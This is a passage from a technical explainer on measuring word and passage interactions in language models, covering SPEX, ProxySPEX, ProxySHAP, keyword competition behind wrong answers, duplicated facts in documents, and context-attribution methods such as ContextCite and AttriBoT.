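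$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}, \qquad F(T) = 2^{-n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} f(S)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

The sign is +1 if S contains an even number of the words in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. For "not good", with the log-odds from the earlier example, the signs are:

| Words kept, S | f(S) | Sign for {good} | Sign for {not} | Sign for {not, good} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
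| neither | 0 | + | + | + |
| "good" | 2 | − | + | − |
| "not" | −0.5 | + | − | − |
| both | −1.5 | − | − | + |
| **Coefficient F(T)** | | −0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

Each coefficient is the average of the four outputs after applying the signs in its column. The coefficient of the empty group is the plain average, which is 0 here. The output for both words is the sum of the coefficients after applying the signs in that row, which gives 0.25 − 1 − 0.75 = −1.5.

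A word's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding that word over all selections of the other words. It equals −2 times the word's coefficient, which gives 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives the average second difference over all contexts, which is −3 here.

The subset expansion describes the same outputs with terms m(T), each of which depends only on fragments made up of words from T. F(T) averages over every possible mask, so independent errors mostly cancel and it is much less sensitive to small irregularities in the output. The term m(T) for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs at full weight, so if each output has an independent error of 0.1, the term has an error of about 0.57. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier algorithm, which searched for the terms m(T) directly, failed in practice because it amplified noise.

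A model is additive in both expansions under the same condition, that every term for two or more words is zero. But an interaction can be simple in one expansion and complicated in the other. If the output is 1 only when all five words of a phrase are present, the subset expansion has a single nonzero term, while the Fourier expansion has 32 coefficients, each of size 1/32. After finding the coefficients, a program can convert them:

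$$m(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{R \supseteq T} F(R)$$

For "good", this gives −2 × (−0.25 − 0.75) = 2, the output for "good" alone.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A 400-word review has 2^400 coefficients, one for each possible group of words. SPEX chooses its masks so that tens of thousands of runs give sums that together include every coefficient, and then identifies which groups account for the large sums.

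**Designed masks.** Imagine a small set of switches, each wired at random to about half of the words. A mask keeps a word if an odd number of its switches are on. With two switches, A and B, suppose "not" is wired to A, "very" to B and "good" to both. The four settings give four masks:

| Switches on | Words kept |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | not, good |
| B | very, good |
| A and B | not, very |

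**Collisions.** Four outputs cannot determine the eight coefficients of a three-word text, but they do determine certain sums of them. For example:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[f(\emptyset) - f(\text{not, good}) - f(\text{very, good}) + f(\text{not, very})\big] = F(\text{good}) + F(\text{not, very})$$

The two coefficients on the right collide, so these masks give only their sum. In the main experiments, SPEX uses eight switches, so 256 outputs give 256 sums. For a 400-word text, each sum typically contains 2^392 coefficients. If the expansion is sparse, many sums contain only one large coefficient, and the rest are tiny.

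**Decoding.** To find which group has the large coefficient, SPEX reruns the same masks with some words flipped from kept to masked or from masked to kept. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped words. In the example, flipping "good" gives −F(good) + F(not, very). If the sum changes sign, the large coefficient must be F(good).

Flipping one word at a time would take 400 rounds for a 400-word text. SPEX instead flips sets of words taken from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communication. With 45 flipped rounds, every group of up to five words has its own pattern of sign changes. The small coefficients in a sum can make some signs wrong, and the code can correct a few of these errors. In the basic version, the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs must be at most five. A refined version also tries alternative readings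 of the least certain signs.

SPEX repeats this process with three random wirings, because groups that collide in one wiring usually separate in another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three wirings. This can leave another sum with only one large coefficient, which SPEX can identify in the next round.

The coefficients found in this way form a surrogate model, which predicts the output for any mask without running the language model again. The procedure takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 runs for a 400-word text and 43,008 for a 1,000-word text, so the number of runs grows slowly with length. With four switches it takes a sixteenth as many runs, but it can separate fewer coefficients.

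### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For sentiment, they used DistilBERT on 160 film reviews. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 100 examples each from DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers masked words in the film reviews and DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. The output was a logit for sentiment and a log-probability score of the model's original answer for the questions.

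They measured faithfulness as R squared on 10,000 new random masks per example. R squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table compares SPEX with the better of two fitted additive surrogates. One is LIME, fitted with LASSO (a linear regression that sets small weights to zero), and the other estimates Banzhaf values.

| Dataset | Words or sentences | Additive | SPEX |
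|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The improvement of about 20% that the paper highlights is relative. On the longest reviews, for example, 0.71 is 12 points, or 20%, higher than 0.59. The gain is much larger on short HotpotQA texts but only 4 points on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words.

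Pairs account for most of SPEX's improvement over the additive surrogate on reviews of 32 to 63 words. A surrogate with every word and every pair scored 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the additive one and 0.93 for SPEX. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, the pair surrogate did slightly better than SPEX, at 0.59 against 0.57. SPEX is most useful where listing all the pairs takes too much computation.

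SHAP did far worse than the fitted additive surrogates, with an R squared of −6.77 on reviews of 256 to 511 words. Shapley values do not necessarily predict the output on half-masked texts well, and sampling error probably makes the fit worse.

On reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept about 100 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. This is weak evidence of sparsity by itself, because SPEX can only find coefficients that stand out in its sums. The results on reviews of 16 to 31 words are more convincing. About 209 coefficients gave an R squared of 0.97, so the rest can have little effect for random masks.

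Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX recovered more marked sentences than other interaction methods. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list that does not show how the parts combine. The recovery score has the same limitation, because an "interaction" that contains only one marked sentence gets full credit. The score therefore tests whether SPEX finds relevant sentences more than whether it groups them correctly.

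### The trolley that is heading away

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it toward one person instead. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. They asked the model whether it is true that the reader should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

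They explained the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, where these words appear together.

The researchers later tested this by replacing words with synonyms. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing only "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answers, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Someone who read the SHAP scores as separate contributions would have expected the first change to help much more.

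The result for "trolley" doesn't quite fit the post's description of the interaction as a synergy. If the error required all four words, replacing "trolley" should have prevented it. Perhaps the model associates "tram" with the puzzle almost as strongly as "trolley", or perhaps the words are partly redundant, so that "pulling" and "lever" are enough without "trolley". Testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms would help distinguish these explanations. Replacing four unrelated words would show how much of the improvement comes just from rewording the prompt.

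Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did about as badly on the same question, with 11.8% correct over 1,000 attempts, but apparently for different reasons. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many individual words in the last sentence, which is about stretching, and found an interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever.

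### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs per prompt, which is expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use hierarchy to reduce this number. Their method has three main steps:

1. Mask the text at random, keeping each word with probability one half, and record the model's output for each mask.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. A decision tree asks about one word at a time ("Is 'not' present?") and ends in a prediction. Boosting adds many small trees, each of which corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones.
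3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keep the largest. An optional regression then adjusts their values to the recorded outputs.

Step 3 needs no further runs of the language model. It starts at the ends of each tree and works back to the first question. Suppose a tree has learned "not good" exactly and asks about "not" first:

| Branch | Without "good" | With "good" | Average | Half the difference (without − with) |
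|---|---|---|---|---|
| without "not" | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| with "not" | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The average of the last column is the coefficient of "good", (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25. Half the difference between its two entries is the coefficient of the pair, (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75. The same calculation on the "Average" column gives 0 for the empty group and 1 for "not". All four coefficients match the earlier table. If there are several trees, the program adds up their results.

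Trees suit hierarchical interactions because the fitting algorithm chooses each question for its immediate benefit. It can find an interaction between "not" and "good" if one of these words already helps to predict the output. In an exclusive-or relation, neither word helps by itself, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either one first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that trees performed poorly on artificial functions made up of isolated five-word coefficients.

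### How hierarchical are the interactions?

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its R squared exceeded 0.9 and kept the groups of words with the k largest coefficients. For each group, they checked what share of the groups formed by removing one word were also kept. This share, which they call the direct subset rate, averaged more than 80%. They measured it on sentiment with DistilBERT and on image captions with CLIP, so the result does not directly cover models that generate text.

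The 80% figure does not show that the model builds meanings up from smaller phrases, for two reasons. First, single words nearly always score 100%, because their only direct subset is the empty group, whose coefficient is the average output and is almost always on the list. A completely additive model would therefore score nearly 100% too. Second, the Fourier expansion itself creates hierarchy. If three words have an effect only when all three are present, every subset of the three gets a coefficient of the same size, although no smaller group has any effect by itself. ProxySPEX relies only on hierarchy among Fourier coefficients, which the measure does capture.

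### Results with fewer runs

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on sentiment and DROP texts of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. They used DistilBERT for sentiment, CLIP for the captions, and Llama models for DROP and HotpotQA. The size of the Llama models is uncertain because the paper's main text lists models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments.

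ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. The comparison used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for a text of n units, or roughly 6,900 to 27,700 for 400 words. As the number of masks grew, LASSO stopped improving but ProxySPEX continued to improve. We would expect this if LASSO had already found nearly the best additive fit and the rest of the output depended on interactions.

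On sentiment and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Each run takes longer with a larger model, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold. About 200 of the coefficients from the trees were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. A person could conceivably read that many, though both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores.

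The surrogate also helps choose which words to remove together. The researchers searched for the set of words whose removal would change the surrogate's output most, then removed those words from the real input. Sets chosen by ProxySPEX changed the model's output over 20% more than sets chosen by LASSO. This check is useful because it starts from the full text and tests a prediction about a group of words.

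### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, which can differ from those of the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce ProxySHAP, which estimates the difference. Let $\hat f$ be the output of the trees and $\phi_T$ any of the standard interaction indices for a group T. These indices are linear, so

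$$\phi_T(f) = \phi_T(\hat f) + \phi_T(f - \hat f)$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly from the trees. Words can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path through it, which makes the calculation fast. In most of the researchers' comparisons, it was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients. ProxySHAP estimates the second part, the correction, from the trees' errors on the masks it has already used.

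The correction removes bias but adds random error. Suppose the true interaction is −3 and the trees give −2. A correction of −1 with a typical error of 0.3 is a clear improvement, but with a typical error of 5 the result is worse than before. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions among k words (with k at least two), the variance of this kind of estimate is at most proportional to

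$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{\text{number of masks}}$$

The proof assumes that the masks are independent of the trees, but ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both because this worked better in practice. For a 100-word text, the numerator, n^(k−1), is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. The researchers recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is far larger than n^(k−1). In their tests, it could still improve pair scores for 90 features with enough masks, but for groups of three it made the results worse above 30 features even with many masks. A long prompt will therefore usually need the uncorrected version.

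Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by a wide margin, both with few masks and with many. KernelSHAP-IQ, an older regression method, had the lowest error for pairs on some datasets with about 30 features when many masks were used. In a separate test on CLIP, ProxySHAP without its correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

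These results provide little evidence about long prompts. Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tables of data, and the only purely text dataset consists of 14-word film reviews. For most of the larger tables, the explained model is made of boosted trees, which favors a method that fits boosted trees. The researchers point this out and report that the advantage also holds for other kinds of models. They also gave ProxySPEX the same default tree settings as ProxySHAP, instead of tuning them as usual. This isolates the effect of the extraction method but may understate how well ProxySPEX can perform.

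### How much an additive model explains

An R squared of 0.62 for the additive surrogate may seem to suggest that interactions play a minor role in long reviews. The Fourier expansion shows why this is misleading. Over all masks, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the empty group. The best additive surrogate captures only the coefficients of single words:

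$$R^2_{\text{additive}} = \frac{\sum_i F(\{i\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2}$$

For "not good", this is (0.0625 + 1)/(0.0625 + 1 + 0.5625) = 0.65. So the best additive surrogate explains 65% of the variance, even though "not good" is one of the clearest examples of an interaction. In the full text, the surrogate predicts that "good" raises the log-odds by 0.5, when it actually lowers them by 1.

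The additive share is 67% for two interchangeable words, such as "superb" and "brilliant", and for two words that matter only together, such as "hot" and "dog". For either kind of group, it falls to 43% with three words and 16% with five. A text consisting entirely of interacting pairs might therefore have an additive R squared of about 0.6.

The gap between the additive surrogate and SPEX also understates how much of the variance comes from interactions. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, the additive surrogate leaves 38% of the variance unexplained. DistilBERT's output depends only on the mask, so any variance that the best additive surrogate cannot explain must come from interactions. The fitted surrogate is probably close to the best one, because it has only a few hundred weights and was fitted to tens of thousands of masks. SPEX explains 14 of those 38 percentage points, and the other 24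 presumably come from interactions that it did not find.

Leave-one-out scores would do worse than the additive surrogates in these tests. When "superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both words score zero and the scores predict an output of 1 for every mask. The output is 0 for the quarter of masks that remove both words, which gives an R squared of −0.33, compared with 0.67 for the best additive fit. LASSO fits single-word scores to the outputs for masked texts, so its results show how well such scores can predict those outputs.

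### Half the words are missing

These tests also use texts that are very different from the one a heatmap explains. A random mask removes about 200 words from a 400-word review, and 95% of such masks remove between 180 and 220, while leave-one-out removes only one. A test on 10,000 random masks will almost never include a nearly complete text.

Some interactions that matter a lot in the full text hardly affect the output under random masking. Suppose a ten-word phrase adds 5 to a logit, but only if all ten words are present. Each word then has a leave-one-out score of 5. But a random mask keeps the whole phrase only once in 1,024 times, so the phrase adds just 0.02 to the variance of the output, and a surrogate could omit it with almost no loss in R squared.

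Other interactions appear only when many words are missing. If a text contains many words about food, for example, deleting several of them might not change the output, and leave-one-out scores of zero would predict this correctly. But the same words could still interact strongly when half the text is masked.

Masking half the text also makes the input unfamiliar to the model, so some of the measured interactions may reflect how the model handles masked text.

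The R squared values therefore show that DistilBERT and Llama are far from additive over the whole range of masks, but they do not measure how badly leave-one-out scores fail when a reader removes two or three words from a complete prompt. ProxySHAP's sampling comes somewhat closer to this case because it first chooses how many words to keep, with every number equally likely. For a 400-word prompt, about one mask in 40 then removes one to ten words. A more direct test would fit two surrogates to only these masks, one with single words and one that also includes pairs, and compare their predictions on new masks of the same kind.

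## Words and passages that hide one another in current language models

For a short question, researchers can run the model on every combination of keywords instead of searching for interactions. There are only 64 ways to keep or remove six keywords, including the nearly complete versions that random masking almost never produces. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When the Wrong Key Wins* to find out why language models answer questions wrongly when they have learned the relevant facts.

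### Keywords that favor different answers

Tong and colleagues open with a question about a musician who has a connection to the label Warner Bros. Records but none to the act All-Stars. The model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. Both fit the first clue, but Clapton had a connection to the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model picks Clapton. They suggest that the model associates Warner Bros. Records more strongly with Clapton, and that this association outweighs the second clue.

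They tested the idea by training three small models further on sentences about invented people. When two people shared a fact but one appeared with it more often, the models' answers to later questions mentioning the fact shifted toward that person. This happened in all three models, although the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3-3B as in Llama-3.2-3B.

The main experiments use ScientistQA, whose questions require a model to choose between two scientists. The output is the log-likelihood of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, each averaged over the answer's tokens. To remove a keyword, the researchers replaced its embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. The leave-one-out score is positive if the keyword shifts the output toward the wrong answer.

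Keywords about awards, education and similar attributes shifted the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.45 on average when its answer was wrong, and by 0.50 when it was correct. Other phrases of the same length shifted it by less than 0.04. A large shift therefore shows that a keyword matters, but does not indicate that the answer is wrong.

The researchers then ran all combinations of two to six keywords for 1,060 questions and sorted the 4,128 pairs into categories, using the paper's own labels:

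| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| Redundancy | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Synergy | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Other | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| Share of interaction from three or more keywords | 28.5% | 29.9% |

Only competition clearly differs between correct and wrong answers. Two keywords compete if their scores have opposite signs and are both larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Competition also occurs in additive models, so it is not an interaction in the sense used here. For example, "warm" and "slow" compete in the bag-of-words classifier from the first section.

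A follow-up test suggests that the competing keywords do act almost separately. The researchers took 91 wrongly answered questions with a strong competing pair and sampled ten new answers for each version of the question:

| Keyword removed | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| the one favoring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| the one favoring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
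| both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

If the two effects were additive, removing both keywords would leave 37.9 + 14.5 − 22.5 = 29.9% correct answers. The actual figure is only 4 points lower. These are averages, so interactions with opposite signs in different questions could cancel out.

In the "redundancy" and "synergy" rows, the paper's definitions seem to reverse the usual meanings. The paper calculates an interaction as the effect of removing both words minus the two separate effects, which is −D(i, j) by the first removal identity. For "hot dog", this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the paper calls negative values redundancy. If the published definitions match the code, about 9% of the pairs are synergies in the sense used here, and fewer than 1% are redundancies.

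Even then, the low figure would not show that redundancy is rare, because the paper's "synergy" category requires both words to have positive scores of their own. Two words that mask each other completely both score zero, so they are classed as "other".

The last row of the first table is the best evidence of interactions. More than a quarter of the total interaction strength comes from groups of three or more keywords, which a list of pairs would not show. Part of this share may come from adding up many small terms, since six keywords form 15 pairs but 42 larger groups.

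### Removing the strongest keyword and testing again

Tong and colleagues also use removal to detect wrong answers. They expect a wrong answer to depend on a misleading keyword that masks a useful one, so that removing the misleading keyword exposes the other. When the answer is correct, removing the strongest keyword should usually just leave the model unsure. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the question into two-word phrases and neutralize each in turn, measuring how much the model's preference for its own answer over the alternative changes.
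2. Delete the phrase with the largest effect.
3. Repeat the scan on the shortened question.
4. Give the results of both scans, along with some of the model's internal vectors, to a simple classifier that predicts whether the original answer was correct.

By the second removal identity, the change in each remaining phrase's score between the two scans measures its interaction with the strongest phrase, without testing all the pairs. (The match is not exact, because the researchers neutralize phrases in the scans but delete the strongest one outright.)

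In one example, the model prefers Peter Higgs to the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, by 0.67. The phrase "received an honorary doctorate" has a score of 1.00 in favor of Higgs. Removing it changes the preference to 0.33 in favor of Hawking. The phrase's score already predicts this reversal (0.67 − 1.00 = −0.33), so the reversal alone is not evidence of an interaction. A change in the scores of the remaining phrases would show an interaction.

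The researchers measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The full test reaches 0.910 on ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has learned, and 0.794 when the set also includes questions whose facts it may not have learned. This difference fits the researchers' explanation, because exposing a useful keyword helps only if the model has learned what follows from it.

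The second scan adds only a little to this result. The first scan alone reaches 0.886, and the model's internal vectors without removal reach 0.894. Removal helps more with other models and topics. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the effects of removal to the internal vectors raised AUROC from 0.762 to 0.853. On questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, the same classifier, without retraining, rose from 0.627 to 0.829.

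The test is weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.76 for all three models. A method that uses internal vectors reached 0.806 for Llama, and one that compares repeated answers reached 0.790. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors often arise over many steps of working, so no single phrase in the question causes them.

Scanning every phrase twice takes about 74 altered inputs per question. Using gradients to choose which phrases to test cuts this to about 38, with an AUROC of 0.905 instead of 0.910. Gradients can miss redundant words, but they work here because they are used only to make a shortlist. The method ranks whole sentences by their three highest-scoring phrases and keeps up to 60% of all phrases. A word with a misleadingly low gradient can therefore stay on the list because of other phrases in its sentence, and its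 score then comes from removing it.

The classifier also reached 0.889 for Llama with randomly chosen phrases, so its good result with phrases chosen by gradients is only weak evidence that gradients find the right words. The choice matters more for Qwen, where random phrases lowered the figure from 0.861 to 0.780.

### Do different models combine the same words?

If interactions came mostly from one model's odd reactions to masked text, other models would be unlikely to share them. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 15 open models, including several versions of Qwen and Llama, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, they chose ten words, ran all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked words, and measured the log-odds of one next word.

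They describe the output with AND terms, which count only when all their words are present, like the terms m(T) in the earlier sections, and OR terms, which count when at least one of their words is present. Describing "superb" and "brilliant" takes three AND terms (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR term, and three interchangeable words take seven AND terms but still only one OR term. Different combinations of AND and OR terms can produce the same outputs, so the method looks for a combination with few large terms.

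An interaction counts as shared if two models have the same kind of term for the same words with the same sign. Prompts had on average 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones, depending on the models. The shared ones were stronger and involved fewer words. The unshared ones largely canceled out, since some raised the output and others lowered it. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77% of the score.

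These percentages probably overstate how similarly the models combine words. Single words count as interactions of order one, so two additive models with similar word weights would also agree. The calculation uses net effects, so interactions that cancel out nearly disappear. The researchers also chose a next word to which both models assigned a high probability, which favors agreement. Separate figures for pairs and larger groups would be more informative. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

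### Facts that appear more than once

In long documents, whole passages can make each other redundant. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a survey report in which 92% of voters saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The 92% figure appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in both forms on page 34. A benchmark that tests where answers come from lists only the chart on page 7 as the correct source.

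They examined 420 questions from two such benchmarks. In MMLongBench-Doc, which uses long PDF files, 19.5% of the test questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the listed source. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses among 15 retrieved quotes, a quote outside the listed sources could supply a required fact in 28% of questions. Copies were most common in financial reports (54% of questions) and rare in tutorial slides (4%).

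Claude, an AI model, annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They found copies in four of the 30 questions that Claude had marked as having none. Correcting for this would raise the rates to about a third in both benchmarks, but the correction is very uncertain because so few questions were checked.

To measure how copies affect removal tests, the researchers gave four models six pages that always included a copy of the relevant fact. They masked either the source listed in the benchmark or every known copy. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly without a mask:

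| Model | Questions | Still correct, listed source masked | Still correct, all copies masked | Correct only until all copies are masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For 41 to 56% of correct answers (last column), masking one source makes the fact seem irrelevant although the answer depends on it. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10% of the answers. The samples are small and the researchers selected questions with copies, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

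Some answers survived even the second mask because the fact was still visible, for example in a figure or a logo. This probably explains part of GPT-6.1 Sol's 53.1%. In a comparison group of facts that supposedly had no copies, 19 of its answers survived masking, and for 14 of them the fact was still on the pages.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Is the region necessary?** Mask that region and see whether the answer changes.
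- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Mask every copy and see whether the answer changes.
- **Which copy did the model read?** Neither test can determine this.

A leave-one-out test is correct to label a document "unnecessary" when a copy of it exists, but that result does not show that the model didn't use the document. When two copies both score zero, the whole effect of masking them together comes from their interaction.

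For the third question, one could change the figure in one copy, say from 92% to 91%, and see which number the model reports. But the two copies would then contradict each other, and the model might handle a contradiction differently from a repetition.

Confusing the first two questions has practical consequences. The EVICT method has a model withhold its answer if masking the region it cites leaves the answer unchanged. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the source listed in the benchmark, EVICT would reject 86% of its correct answers to questions with copies. DocAttriBench, a benchmark built by masking one region at a time, kept 68% of the suitable questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. It therefore underrepresents the questions on which one-region tests are least reliable.

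Masking every copy requires finding the copies first. Yuan and colleagues automated this step by having a model state the fact in the listed source, search for similar passages, and check whether each one establishes the same fact by itself. Masking the accepted passages lowered survival from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three smaller models, compared with 20–24% when the researchers masked all the annotated copies in the same way. A simpler rule that masks every passage containing the same number or phrase lowered survival to 8–21%, but it masked three times as much of the page and changed three times as many results in the comparison group.

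### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite is a widely used way to score the passages in a prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually treat each sentence as one source and proceed as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of sources, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Record the probability that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log-odds.
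3. Repeat this for several random selections.
4. Fit a linear model to the results with LASSO. Each source's weight is its score.

One example concerns a statement that Llama-3-8B made about the weather in Antarctica, given a context of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would need 98 removals to explain the statement, but 32 random removals were enough. Thirty-two results would not normally determine 98 weights, but they did here because only two sentences mattered and LASSO looks for a solution with few nonzero weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to individual tokens and gives the same reason for using LASSO.

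Removing both sentences also had about the same effect as the two separate removals combined, so their effects were almost additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that linear models are often accurate in this setting, which seems plausible for a response that depends on a few separate facts, each in one sentence.

One test of the scores is to remove random groups of sources and compare the predicted ranking of the outputs with the actual ranking. The rank correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if the two rankings match exactly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports values from 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite across three models and three datasets. For each model, the lowest value was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Interactions would be expected to be most common there, but other differences between the datasets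 could also explain the result.

A high rank correlation does not rule out redundancy. Suppose two passages are interchangeable, so that the output is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of ½ and predicts ¼ with neither passage, ¾ with one and 1¼ with both, while the actual outputs are 0, 1 and 1. Across the four possible combinations, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs is still 0.82.

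ContextCite handles copies better than leave-one-out because some of its random selections remove both copies, but it splits the credit between them. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their documents, the listed source had an average rank of 2.7 if the fact had no copy and 13.0 if it did. With copies, the listed source got about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together got about as much as a single source usually gets.

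The size of the split depends on the number of copies. With a large number of random selections and no LASSO penalty, each copy's weight is its average effect over all selections of the others. A copy has an effect only if all the others are missing, which happens half the time with two copies but only a quarter of the time with three:

| Identical copies | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Linear fit, each | Linear fit, total |
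|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With three or more copies, even the total falls. The LASSO penalty makes this worse because it lowers each weight by roughly the same amount, so it can remove several small weights where it would keep one large one. A fact that a document repeats five times could therefore disappear from the list of sources.

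### Faster leave-one-out for long contexts

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts that make leave-one-out scoring of passages more than 300 times faster. Reusing stored calculations for the text before the removed passage saves about half the work. A smaller model from the same family can estimate the scores or rule out unimportant passages. The method also scores whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the highest-scoring ones.

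The last shortcut assumes additivity, meaning that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97, so the assumption seems to work well for typical paragraphs there. However, the correlation would be the same if every sum were off by the same factor, and an average over many paragraphs can hide the few that contain duplicates.

Suppose a ten-paragraph document states the decisive fact in paragraphs 3 and 7, and the method keeps the two highest-scoring paragraphs. Removing only paragraph 3 or only paragraph 7 changes nothing, so both score near zero and the method will probably discard them. If it keeps paragraph 3 but not paragraph 7, the sentence stating the fact in paragraph 3 gets the full score because the other copy is gone. In both cases, the user can't tell from the scores that there were two copies.

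If both copies are in the same paragraph, the paragraph gets a high score and the method keeps it, but each of the two sentences then scores zero. Looking for paragraphs that score much higher than the sum of their sentences' scores could help detect this. Liu and colleagues evaluate their method by how well it finds the passages with the highest leave-one-out scores, so their tests cannot reveal passages that leave-one-out misses.

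### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also duplicate something the model learned in training. Removing the passage then changes little because the model can answer without it. This is the same redundancy as with "superb" and "brilliant", except that nobody can mask the copy the model learned in training.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this with cybersecurity questions. The researchers trained three models further on a set of documents, then paired each question with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of that training. They compared the scores from four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after the training.

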